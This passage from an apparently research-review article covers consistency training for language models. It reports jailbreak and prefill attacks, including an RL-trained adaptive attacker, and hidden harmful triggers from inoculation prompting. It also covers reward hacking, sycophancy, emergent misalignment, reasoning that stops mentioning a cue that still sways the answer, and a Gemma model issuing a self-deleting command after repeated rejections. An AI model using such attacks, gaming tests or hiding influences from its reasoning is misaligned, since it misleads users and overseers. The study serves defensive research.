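The correction recovered more than half of the loss in five of the six rows, but it also made two models lose more than a tenth of their accuracy on clean prompts. Such a correction makes sense only if a large share of users' messages contain noise. Results also varied widely around these averages from task to task, especially for Llama on layout changes. The researchers had selected tasks on which the model did well with clean prompts and measurably worse with noise, which favours the method.

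The test for layout changes used layouts that had not contributed to the correction, so it shows that the correction transfers to new layouts. Each correction was specific to one type of noise, and the results don't show whether a correction calculated from layouts would help with typos.

In a smaller experiment, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues applied the idea to written answers by correcting activations inside Qwen3 8B. Typos and similar noise lowered the model's score on maths problems by 34.3 points. A correction at layer 8 recovered 68.8% of the loss, while one at layer 32 made the loss about 80% larger. On two sets of factual questions and a summarisation test, early corrections also recovered most or all of the loss, and late ones lowered scores further.

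## 2026: adaptive attackers and long conversations as tests of transfer

Most tests of these methods use a fixed list of perturbed prompts, but in live use people respond to what the model writes. Someone who wants to get past a refusal reads it and rewrites the request, and a customer booking a train may supply the details over five messages. Developers can't list such inputs in advance because each one depends partly on the model's earlier replies. Several studies from 2026 trained and tested models under these conditions.

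### Scoring the responses a model gives now

Unlike BCT, on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the method of Han and colleagues, uses responses that the model writes during training. It starts with two identical copies of a model: a student, whose weights change, and a teacher, whose weights stay frozen. Each training step has four parts:

1. The student reads a perturbed prompt and samples a response.
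2. The program records the probability that the student gave each token of the response.
3. The teacher reads the clean prompt followed by the student's response, and gives its own probability for each token.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights, making tokens less likely where the student's probability was higher than the teacher's and more likely where it was lower.

The comparison for token $t$ is the log-ratio of the two probabilities:

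$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x},\, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a user asks whether they have to change trains and adds that they're fairly sure they do. The student starts its reply with "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. The teacher, which doesn't receive the remark, gives them probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. If the student samples "Yes", the log-ratio is log(0.6/0.05), or 2.48, and training makes "Yes" less likely. If it samples "No", the log-ratio is −0.87, and training makes "No" more likely. The average log-ratio, weighted by how often the student gives each reply, is 1.14, which is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

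BCT would train the student on the teacher's stored "No" reply, whatever the student currently writes. If the student has begun, "You mentioned changing, so let me look at that," BCT gives it no practice at continuing from there, because the stored reply doesn't contain those words. OPCT scores every token of the student's own reply.

Because of the extra sampling, training three models against sycophancy took about 48 hours with OPCT, compared with about 2.5 hours for the fixed-response versions. Like BCT, OPCT can only teach behavior that the teacher already shows on the clean prompt.

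### Wrong suggestions on new questions

Han and colleagues trained three open-weight models to ignore wrong suggestions in multiple-choice questions. They compared OPCT with training on the teacher's fixed responses, which is essentially BCT. The first four rows show how often each model chose the suggested wrong answer, in percent.

| Model | Before training | Fixed responses | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
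| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 | 12.9 | 8.6 |
| Nemotron 30B | 18.8 | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9 | 8.7 | 6.7 |
| Average | 15.4 | 11.2 | 8.1 |
| Average biased reasoning rate | 9.7 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

When nobody suggested the wrong answers, the models still chose them about 5.7% of the time. With those mistakes subtracted (last row), OPCT removed 75% of the suggestions' influence, compared with 43% for fixed responses.

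One test question was what increases the risk of lung cancer, and the prompt attributed a wrong answer, saturated fat, to "a leading expert". The original Qwen3-8B cited a relevant medical trial and identified the right answer (high-dose beta-carotene supplements), but then chose the expert's answer. The version trained on fixed responses did the same. The OPCT version cited the trial and answered correctly.

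The test used 60 wordings of the suggestion and 2,000 questions that were not in the training data. But the training data contained the same sorts of suggestion, including confident opinions, hesitant guesses and appeals to authority. The results therefore show that OPCT works on new questions and probably on new wordings, but not whether it transfers to another kind of perturbation.

Every suggestion was also wrong, in both training and the test, whereas Chua and colleagues had chosen theirs at random. A model that learned to reject whatever the user proposed would therefore score very well on this test.

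The comparison also varied the number of responses, not only their source. OPCT sampled four responses to each perturbed prompt, whereas the fixed-response versions learned from one response per question, so some of OPCT's advantage may come from having more varied text to learn from.

A separate experiment did test transfer between subjects. The teacher received the user's request and a safety fact, while the student received only the request. For a recipe request, for example, the fact could be that children under two shouldn't eat whole cherry tomatoes. Training covered medicines, chemicals, cybersecurity and the safety of older people, while the test covered children, animals and the outdoors. OPCT did better than fixed responses on two of three models and equally well on the third. This is evidence that the habit of mentioning hazards carries over to new subjects. It is weaker evidence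 of robustness, because the student's prompt contained no misleading addition to ignore.

### An attacker trained against each model

For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests, each disguised as role play or fiction, and tested on 100 other requests disguised in the same style. They then built an adaptive attacker, which adjusts its inputs to the model it is attacking.

The attacker was a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. It received a harmful request and three example jailbreaks, wrote a new jailbreak, and was shown the target's reply and a score from a judge model. It could then revise its attempt up to four times. The researchers used reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the reward, to train a separate attacker against each version of each model. They used 15 of the test requests for training and 83 others to measure the results. During measurement,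 each attacker had eight sessions per request, or up to 40 attempts, and the model failed if any of them worked.

The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Fixed jailbreaks: untrained | BCT | OPCT | Adaptive attacker: untrained | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

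BCT and OPCT gave nearly the same results against the fixed jailbreaks. Their results differed more against the adaptive attackers, at least for the two Qwen models, where the attackers succeeded on 14 and 10 of the 83 requests after BCT but on none and one after OPCT.

The paper is inconsistent about BCT's result. The abstract gives an average defence rate of 87%, so 13% of attacks succeeded. The introduction states that the attacker broke 87% of requests, which probably reverses the abstract's figure. The results section gives an average attack success rate of 5%, while the detailed results in the appendix average 9.6%. The table above uses the appendix results because only these come with a sample size and margins of error. In every version except the introduction's, BCT stops most attacks and OPCT stops more.

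An adaptive attacker is a harder test than a fixed list, but it may not try new kinds of attack. This one started from role-play jailbreaks that the researchers had collected for the defenders' training requests, so its attempts probably stayed close to that style. The experiment doesn't show how OPCT would perform against requests in code or a more capable attacker. Even for role play, zero successes in 83 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to 4.4%.

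### What the protection costs

Han and colleagues also measured general ability after jailbreak training, reporting percentage scores on difficult science questions (GPQA), mathematics problems (MATH-500) and a test of following precise instructions (IFEval).

| Model | Training | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| | BCT | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
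| | OPCT | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| | BCT | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| | OPCT | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| | BCT | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| | OPCT | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

BCT left gpt-oss-20b able to solve only 6.8% of the mathematics problems. The adaptive attacker never succeeded against it, but this is weak evidence of robustness, since a model that can no longer do ordinary tasks is also of little use to an attacker.

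OPCT usually did less damage, but the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title doesn't describe all of these results. Qwen3-8B lost 21.6 points in mathematics, almost as much as with BCT, and Qwen3-4B lost 15.9 points in instruction following. The small dataset may be part of the reason. The models trained on the same 100 harmful requests between 5 and 18 times, with no ordinary requests mixed in. After sycophancy training, which used far more varied questions, gpt-oss-20b stayed within about 7 points of its original scores with OPCT but lost between 15 and 35 points with fixed responses.

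### Requests that arrive in pieces

An ordinary user can cause failures without trying to mislead the model. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* measured such failures in more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. In one, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. If a model answers "three hours" before the last message, its answer leaves out the melting, which raises the correct answer to five hours.

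Another language model played the user, revealing at most one detail per message and choosing whichever fitted the conversation best. As a control, the researchers listed the same details in a single message. If a model succeeds with the list but fails in the conversation, the rewording of the request can't have caused the failure.

The researchers distinguished a model's aptitude (its performance in the best runs of a conversation) from its unreliability (the gap between its best and worst runs). Splitting a request across turns slightly reduced aptitude and greatly increased unreliability. The same model could solve a problem in one run and fail in the next, depending on what it wrote early on. Models tended to propose complete solutions too soon, guess at missing details and keep relying on those guesses after the user had supplied the facts. Performance fell even in two-turn conversations.

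The simulated users always supplied every detail and stayed on topic, so the researchers expect models to do worse in real conversations. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), which rewards models for correct answers and for not answering when information is missing, found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only about 60% of their single-message performance in multi-turn conversations. Both models date from 2025, so the loss may differ in the newest systems.

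### Learning from the same request in one message

A model that can solve a problem given in one message could teach itself to solve it when the details are spread over several. Chen and colleagues do this in two stages. They first fine-tune the model on conversations in which it asks for missing details and answers only when it has them all. This makes it too hesitant, so the second stage trains the final answer. The fine-tuned model writes its own replies in a conversation until the last detail arrives. It is then trained to match the next-token probabilities that the original model gives for the final answer after reading all the details in one message.

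In this comparison, the original model wrote the final answer, as in BCT, but the student wrote the earlier replies, as it would in use. The table shows percent accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Model | One message, original | In pieces, original | In pieces, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
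| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 |

Training closed at least three quarters of the gap for every model. It had little effect on most models' accuracy on single messages, though the smallest model lost 7.6 points when the pieces came as a list.

An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B supports Han and colleagues' case for training on a model's current responses. The first stage alone raised accuracy on split problems from 44.7% to 55.6%. Adding the second stage raised it to 60.0% when the earlier replies came from a fixed collection, and to 71.7% when they came from the student itself. This comparison is cleaner than the one between BCT and OPCT because only the source of the earlier replies changed. A stronger teacher did not give the same benefit, as ordinary distillation from Llama 3.1 8B lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 39.2% to 30.7%.

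Chen and colleagues also tested the mathematics-trained models on database queries and tool calls, after briefly fine-tuning each model on 45 to 201 examples of the new task. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on split requests rose from 31.4% to 62.0% on database queries and from 45.0% to 84.9% on tool calls. They didn't compare these results with those of an original model given the same fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the mathematics training contributed. For two models, the fine-tuning also corrected formatting errors that had lowered their original scores on tool calls.

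The simulated users in the main tests never changed their minds. In a small additional test, the user gave a false value and later corrected it, and the trained Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as with a cooperative user. A booking system must handle such corrections, as when a customer changes Friday to Saturday, but one preliminary test on one model is weak evidence that trained models can do so.

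*Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports transfer to new tasks without further training. The model keeps a short running summary instead of rereading the whole conversation. It was trained by reinforcement learning only on school mathematics problems split into pieces, but it also improved on harder mathematics and on questions about long texts. Models trained to use the summary did better than models trained on full conversations, even when both could read the full conversation in the test. The new tasks differ substantially from the training problems, but the main difficulty in both is that information arrives in pieces.

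### When the model's own replies are the problem

In a long conversation, the model reads its own earlier replies as well as the user's messages. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, tested how much the model's own replies contribute to the failures. In conversations where an untrained model had received a request in pieces, they deleted the model's replies and had it answer the user's messages again. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

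| Task | With its earlier replies | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 16.8 | 54.5 |
| Mathematics | 60.2 | 78.0 |
| Database queries | 38.2 | 43.2 |
| Python functions | 74.4 | 79.9 |

The user's messages were identical in both columns, so the improvement must come from removing the replies. Tool calls improved most, probably because the model otherwise builds on a half-finished call from an early reply.

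Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models get lost mainly because of a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not a lack of ability. The deletion experiment supports the view that models often have the ability. But it also shows that the user's wording was clear enough for the model to give many correct answers once its own replies were deleted. Database queries may be different, since deleting the replies helped only a little.

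Zheng and colleagues turned the deletion into a training method that works much like OPCT. The student generates its replies in an ordinary conversation. A reference copy scores one of the intermediate replies given only the user's messages up to that point, and scores the final answer given all the user's messages and the complete request. The reference's weights are a slowly updated moving average of the student's. The method gives less weight to an intermediate reply that has drifted far from what the reference would generate, because the reference's scores may then be unreliable.

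On average over the four tasks, this training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on split requests from 52.8% to 66.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 53.0%, and the better of two reinforcement learning methods reached 57.6%. Accuracy on complete requests fell slightly, from 79.3% to 78.6%. Correcting only the final answer, without training on intermediate replies, raised accuracy on split requests to 61.6%, about two thirds of the full gain.

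Zheng and colleagues trained a separate set of added weights for each task, so these results don't test transfer between tasks. They also trained a single set on all four tasks, and it averaged 68.3% on split requests. A developer therefore doesn't need a different model for every task, but the experiment doesn't show whether training on mathematics would help with tool calls.

### Matching attention and MLP activations

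Gautam and colleagues extended consistency training to other parts of a model and other kinds of misleading context. In each layer of a typical language model, attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. ACT matches the running total that both parts add to, while the two new methods match what happens inside one part.

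Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares attention weights. For each token, each of the model's attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over the current and earlier tokens. If a head puts much of its weight on the user's remark about Harrogate, less remains for the question itself. Let $A$ be these weights for the clean prompt and $\tilde{A}$ the weights for the perturbed one. The loss averages a symmetric version of the KL divergence over all layers, heads and shared tokens:

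$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AttCT}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde{A}\|M)\right], \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + \tilde{A})$$

MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the activations $h$ and $\tilde{h}$ inside the MLP by the angle between them, so their size doesn't matter:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MLPCT}} = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{h \cdot \tilde{h}}{\|h\|\,\|\tilde{h}\|}\right]$$

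The MLP's weights stay fixed during this training, so the model can reduce the loss only by changing its attention, which changes the information that reaches the MLP.

Both methods worked well against misleading cues in multiple-choice questions. Averaged over five models, AttCT removed 98% of the cues' influence and MLPCT 81%, compared with 96% for ACT and 22% for BCT. As with ACT, the benefit transferred poorly to opinion questions, where models trained with either new method still agreed with the user 84% of the time.

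Results on jailbreaks varied by model. AttCT cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks on Gemma 3 27B from 49% to 24%. It raised the rate from 6% to 27% on Qwen3 4B, which had refused almost everything. AttCT could therefore make an already cautious model less safe.

### Prefilled responses, personas and repeated rejection

The remaining tests put the misleading text into the model's response, into a list of facts or into a whole conversation. In this table, lower percentages are better.

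| Problem | No training | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled responses, Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 0 | 50 | 46 | – |
| Prefilled responses, Gemma 3 27B | 36 | 0 | 80 | 36 | – |
| Harmful personas adopted | 93 | 0 | 39 | 49 | 0 |
| Distress after 20 rejections, chat requests | 62 | 0 | 90 | 85 | 89 |
| Distress after 20 rejections, puzzles | 89 | 0 | 87 | 91 | 95 |

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's response, such as "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from there. The table shows how much this increased compliance with harmful requests, in percentage points. The methods that match internal activations can't learn from pairs of prompts that differ only in the prefill. These models process text from left to right, so the activations on the user's request are the same with or without a prefill, which leaves no difference for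 training to reduce.

BCT trains a model on what comes after the request. Gautam and colleagues adapted it so that, at each position in the prefill, the model learns to give the next-token probabilities it would have given at the start of its response. They also added some ordinary refusals to the training data. The test used harmful requests from another collection, so the protection transferred to new requests. They didn't train a model on the refusals alone, so it's hard to tell how much the refusals contributed.

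The persona test starts with harmless facts about a person, such as a birthplace, hobbies and diet. After 32 facts about a harmful figure, the untrained model, a version of Gemma, gave that figure's identity as its own 93% of the time. The researchers trained it with facts about Hitler only and tested it on 44 personas. BCT eliminated the behaviour for all of them, and training on Gandhi instead worked just as well. MLPCT also eliminated it, but lowered the judge's ratings from 90 to 60 out of 100 for answers the model gave after facts about harmless people.

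This result may overstate transfer. Although 43 of the personas were new, the four test questions, including "What is your name?", were also among the 19 used in training. A model could have learned fixed answers to those four and passed regardless of the facts that came before them.

For the third problem, a simulated user rejected 20 answers in a row with neutral messages that gave no reason. Gemma 3 27B increasingly produced text that resembled emotional distress, and the table shows how often a judge model rated it as severe on the last turn. When the system prompt included a command that would delete the model, Gemma issued it in 42% of conversations about ordinary requests. BCT, which used calm answers to the original question as targets, reduced this rate to 2% and eliminated the text rated as severe distress. A control model with the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning improved on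 puzzles but got worse on ordinary requests, so further fine-tuning alone doesn't explain BCT's effect.

The activation methods failed here for a different reason. The clean prompt contains only the question, so most of the long exchange of answers and rejections in the perturbed prompt has no clean counterpart. Matching activations therefore doesn't train the model how to reply to the twentieth rejection, whereas BCT trains it on a reply.

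### Transfer from one problem to another

Gautam and colleagues then tested three of the trained versions of Gemma 3 27B on problems not included in the training. The first results column shows how much of the original influence of misleading suggestions remained. The second gives the average distress score on puzzles, from 0 to 10. The third shows how many percentage points a separate set of prefill attacks added to compliance.

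| Training | Suggestions | Distress | Prefill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.50 | 52 |
| Misleading suggestions (MLPCT) | **4%** | 5.91 | 34 |
| Jailbreaks (BCT) | 42% | 0.81 | 34 |
| Repeated rejection (BCT) | 94% | **0.54** | 40 |

Bold marks the problem each version was trained on. Jailbreak training helped with all three other problems, including repeated rejection, which has little in common with a disguised harmful request. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the distress score to 3.20, about a third of the way. Training on the other problems transferred less well. Training on repeated rejection hardly reduced the influence of suggestions, and training on suggestions made distress worse.

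It is unclear how rejection training affects jailbreaks, because the paper reports the same result in two opposite ways. A score on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87%, which is the share of attacks that succeeded according to the main text, but the share of harmful requests that the model refused according to an appendix. In a post about the work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues repeat the first reading and explain that a model trained to stay calm and keep helping will also help with dangerous requests. This is plausible, but the contradictory figures can't confirm it.

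The effect of training also depended on the position of the misleading text. The researchers gave the rejection-trained model facts about five real people, four of them notorious for violence. Training raised the average safety rating of its answers from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after. The effect of Jia and Liang's distracting sentences had similarly depended on position.

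BCT transferred better between wordings of a hidden trigger. Researchers who fine-tune a model on harmful examples sometimes add an instruction describing the harmful trait, so that the model shows the trait only when the instruction is present. Restoring the instruction later made 29% to 40% of responses harmful. Gautam and colleagues applied BCT using about 200 of the model's own responses to conversations without the instruction. This reduced harmful responses to nearly zero, and paraphrases and indirect versions of the instruction produced them at most 4% of the time. Some prompts that openly asked for malicious behaviour still produced harmful responses.

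Gautam, Shah and colleagues recommend that developers match activations when misleading text surrounds an otherwise unchanged prompt, and train on outputs when the problem develops over a response or a conversation. Their results on prefills and repeated rejection support the second recommendation. The first suits misleading suggestions better than jailbreaks, where AttCT helped some models and harmed another.

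The evidence for all these methods comes from fairly small models. Han, Chen, Zheng, Gautam and their colleagues trained only open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. Google DeepMind tried BCT and ACT on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025, but as an experiment. These studies don't show whether any AI company uses such training in the models it releases.

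## 2026: how training for consistency can do harm

Training a model to answer a perturbed prompt as it answers the clean one makes sense only if the clean answer is good. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 clean questions wrong. Adding a user's remark to every question causes 12 new errors but helps the model correct 5 of its old ones. A developer then trains the model on its own clean responses until it answers every question with a remark exactly as it answers the clean version.

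| Questions | Right when clean | Right with remarks, before training | Right with remarks, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 that the model gets right | 80 | 68 | 80 |
| 20 that it gets wrong | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| All 100 | 80 | 73 | 80 |

The score with remarks rises from 73 to 80, and relative degradation falls from 8.8% to zero. But the model now gives the same 20 wrong answers even to users whose remarks would have helped it. A test that only checks whether the answers with and without remarks match would count all 20 as successes.

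### Faults that shrank and faults that grew

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, write the general objective of such training as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\left[d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\, f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two ways of perturbing it or of sampling a response. The function $f_\theta$ gives whatever the developer wants to keep the same, such as the response or the activations, and $d$ measures the distance between the two results. The formula contains no correct answer, so a model that gives the same harmful reply every time has a loss of zero.

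To find out what this training does to a model that already has a fault, they first created the fault by fine-tuning on bad examples. They used four:

- reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task, for example by writing code that only returns the answers to known tests
- emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples (here, risky financial advice) also behaves badly on unrelated questions
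- a spurious correlation, in which the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambience
- sycophancy, in which the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem

They tested seven methods on open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Two were BCT and ACT. The other five trained the model on selected, revised or self-scored versions of new responses it had written. The table gives the average percentage-point change in how often each fault appeared in models with up to 20 billion parameters.

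| Fault | Average rate before | ACT | BCT | Other five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −55.2 | −48.5 | −9.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −17.2 | −17.5 | −1.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | +9.5 | −13.2 | −0.3 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +18.8 | +10.0 | +4.2 |

ACT reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs, and BCT in 7 of 20. Both methods almost always reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but some of that improvement may come from damage to the models' general abilities. On MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%, the models averaged 28.2% after ACT and 25.7% after BCT. A model that can only guess at exam questions is probably also bad at finding ways to cheat. The damage isn't inevitable, since Gautam and colleagues used the same two methods and report almost no change in MMLU scores.

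Africa and Mani attribute the pattern to how stable each fault is. Sycophantic replies followed a rigid template of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. Training a model to reply consistently should then strengthen sycophancy and weaken reward hacking. As evidence, they compared training targets written by an 8B and a 70B model, which diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This comparison measures how two models differ, not how one model's replies vary when the prompt changes.

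They also suggest that BCT and ACT made these models more sycophantic, the opposite of what Irpan and colleagues had found, because the models' clean responses were already sycophantic. Their own example fits this explanation poorly, since its clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and includes no user's answer to agree with. The experiment shows that consistency training can make an existing fault worse, but it doesn't show that the models copied the fault from their clean responses.

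As a control for the other five methods, the researchers trained models on one ordinary response per prompt, without selecting or revising it. This lowered reward hacking by 7.1 points and sycophancy by 0.7, whereas having the model revise its own drafts raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. Much of the fall in reward hacking therefore came from fine-tuning on the model's own text, while selection or revision seems to have contributed to the rise in sycophancy.

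The effects also depended on the model. At 70 billion parameters, none of ten runs with these five methods reduced reward hacking, which rose by an average of 23.0 points. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned only to predict text, but barely changed in the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions.

Africa and Mani therefore recommend removing stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, for example with supervised examples or human feedback. They warn developers not to assume that choosing among more candidate responses makes the training safer. After the training, developers should search again for harmful behaviour in a model of the size they plan to release.

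### An influence the model no longer mentions

Even a good clean response never mentions the user's remark, because the clean prompt didn't contain one. BCT therefore trains the model to leave the remark out of its reasoning as well as to choose the clean answer. The model can lower part of its loss by dropping a sentence such as "The user thinks the change is at Harrogate", even if the remark still decides the answer. The reasoning would then mislead anyone who reads it to find out why the model gave that answer.

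In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues tested whether this happens. They measured how often responses mentioned a cue when it had switched the model's answer to the one the cue suggested. After BCT, both models mentioned the cue much less often, for the trained cue and for the five held-out cues on average. Models fine-tuned on clean prompts alone showed no such drop.

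Some of these switches happen by chance, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If training removes most of the real influence, a larger share of the remaining switches happen by chance, where the model has no influence to mention. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop in mentions, because the researchers' own method reduced the influence of held-out cues on Llama 3.1 8B about as much as BCT did, without a significant fall in mentions.

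That method, rate matching, ignores the wording of responses and compares only how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose a model chooses option B in 40% of its responses when a user suggests B, and in 5% when no one does. Each response to the prompt with the suggestion receives the reward

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

where $p$ is 0.40, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.05, and $T$ is 1 if the response chooses B and 0 otherwise. A response that chooses B receives −0.35 × 0.60, or −0.21, and any other response receives +0.14. Reinforcement learning then makes B less likely, until the two rates are equal and every reward is zero. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so the model can still write that the user suggested B.

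Rate matching reduced the trained cue's influence less than BCT did. On the held-out cues, the two methods did equally well on Llama, but only rate matching helped OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on average. After rate matching, neither model mentioned any held-out cue significantly less often, and GPT-OSS-20B mentioned them more often on average. But GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained cue less often, so rate matching didn't eliminate the problem. The measure of mentions was also lenient, because it counted any text that wouldn't make sense without the cue. A reader who didn't know what to look for would probably notice fewer mentions.

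Rate matching used only 64 training questions, whereas BCT needed about 2,000 to have a significant effect. But rate matching sampled 128 responses to both versions of each question, or 16,384 in total. It also works when no clean prompt exists. For instance, a developer could write a request in ten languages and train the model to refuse it equally often in all of them. However, rate matching trains the model towards the reference rate even when that rate is wrong. If a model chooses a particular wrong answer 20% of the time on clean prompts, perfect rate matching would make it choose that answer 20% of the time on perturbed prompts too.

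### Edits that should have changed the answer

A booking system that has learned to disregard remarks after a request might also disregard "Sorry, I meant Saturday." This kind of over-stability was already a problem in early dialogue models, but the evidence on large language models is mostly indirect. In experiments by Gupta, Zhang and Jin, consistency training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. Chua and colleagues found that it made their model worse at tasks that required repeating a user's mistake. In both cases the model disregarded something useful the user had written, but neither experiment changed a detail of the request.

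A direct test would be to train a chat model to ignore one kind of edit, then give it edits of the same form that should change its response. No one seems to have run such a test on large language models. The closest dialogue experiment is Chen and colleagues' small test of user corrections, but they trained the model to combine details from several messages, not to ignore any.

In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, Dong and Qin (2026) ran a direct test on a different type of neural network. Its task resembles planning a railway. Given the possible lines between towns and the cost of each, the network must find the cheapest set of lines that connects every town. Adding a new region that joins the map by a single line can't change the best choice among the old lines, but if the region joins by two lines, a cheaper route through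 it may make an old line unnecessary.

The researchers trained the network to keep its answer when a region was joined by one line, then tested it on that edit and on two edits that should change the answer. The ranges in the table cover three versions of the training.

| Edit | Correct reaction | Answer changed, before training | Answer changed, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New region joined by one line | Keep the answer | 2.91% | 0.52–2.02% |
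| New region joined by two lines | Change the answer | 97.6% | 66.0–79.0% |
| Lower cost for a line on the old map | Change the answer | About 99.5% | About 99.5% |

Accuracy on unaltered maps of this size hardly changed. The network had partly learned to ignore new regions whether or not they mattered. A test that only changed costs on the old map would have missed this. A developer could make the same mistake with a booking system by training it to ignore later remarks, then testing it only with new dates in the original request.

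The loss of sensitivity was avoidable in this task. When Dong and Qin split each map into parts that can't affect one another and ran the original network on each part separately, it made no unnecessary changes and remained as sensitive as before. Conversations can't be divided so neatly. We also can't infer much about chatbots from the size of the drop, because these were small networks solving artificial problems. The result is still useful for designing tests, which should include edits that matter but have the same form as the edits the model has learned to ignore.

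### The case for consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for consistency more often. Standard training scores each response separately, but some faults appear only when responses are compared. If a model praises an essay to a user who likes it and criticises it to a user who doesn't, each reply may look reasonable by itself. They also argue that judging whether two responses are consistent is much easier than writing a consistent response, so language models can do much of the checking.

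Their idea of consistency includes changes as well as sameness. For an edit $g$ and a model $f$, they distinguish two rules:

$$f(g(x)) = f(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$$

Invariance requires the response to stay the same after the edit, while equivariance requires it to change in a matching way. If $g$ replaces Friday with Saturday in a booking request, $g'$ does the same in the booking. BCT and ACT enforce only invariance. Training on both rules would penalise a model that ignored the new date, so equivariance is a plausible remedy for the problem Dong and Qin found.

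Someone still has to decide which rule applies to each edit. Pres and colleagues acknowledge the objection that their approach only moves the difficulty to this decision, but they think it is often easier to specify how responses should relate than to specify the responses themselves. They also accept that a model could avoid contradicting itself by becoming too cautious, so they recommend combining consistency training with training that rewards helpful and specific answers. They leave open when consistency training makes a model more robust and when it makes the model harmfully rigid. The paper presents no new experiments and relies on earlier results and reasoning.

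### Repairing misbehaviour tied to one prompt

The argument for BCT is strongest when a model behaves well on clean prompts and badly only when a particular text is added. One example is the hidden triggers that Gautam and colleagues nearly disabled with BCT. These came from inoculation prompting, which trains a model on harmful examples with an added instruction that describes the harmful trait, so that the model rarely shows the trait without the instruction.

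In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah compared this repair with fine-tuning on 200 ordinary instructions. That fine-tuning removed only part of the problem, so additional training alone doesn't explain the result. BCT worked in three models and for three kinds of harmful data, such as dangerous sports advice.

The repair was weakest against an instruction describing the model as "a malicious, evil assistant", which still produced harmful responses 11% to 17% of the time. Before any of this fine-tuning, the models had responded harmfully to that instruction 60.1% of the time on average, so part of the remaining problem already existed.

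A commenter on the post asked whether BCT might teach a model to ignore its system instructions regardless of their content. The project team replied that the model might ignore instructions to give harmful advice, and said it was interested in testing which abilities the training harms. The published results don't settle this. A simple test would be to give the repaired models harmless instructions, such as "answer in French", and measure how often they comply.

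Africa supervised this project and co-wrote the rate-matching paper, so much of the evidence on the harms and the remedies comes from overlapping teams.

### Filtering the clean responses

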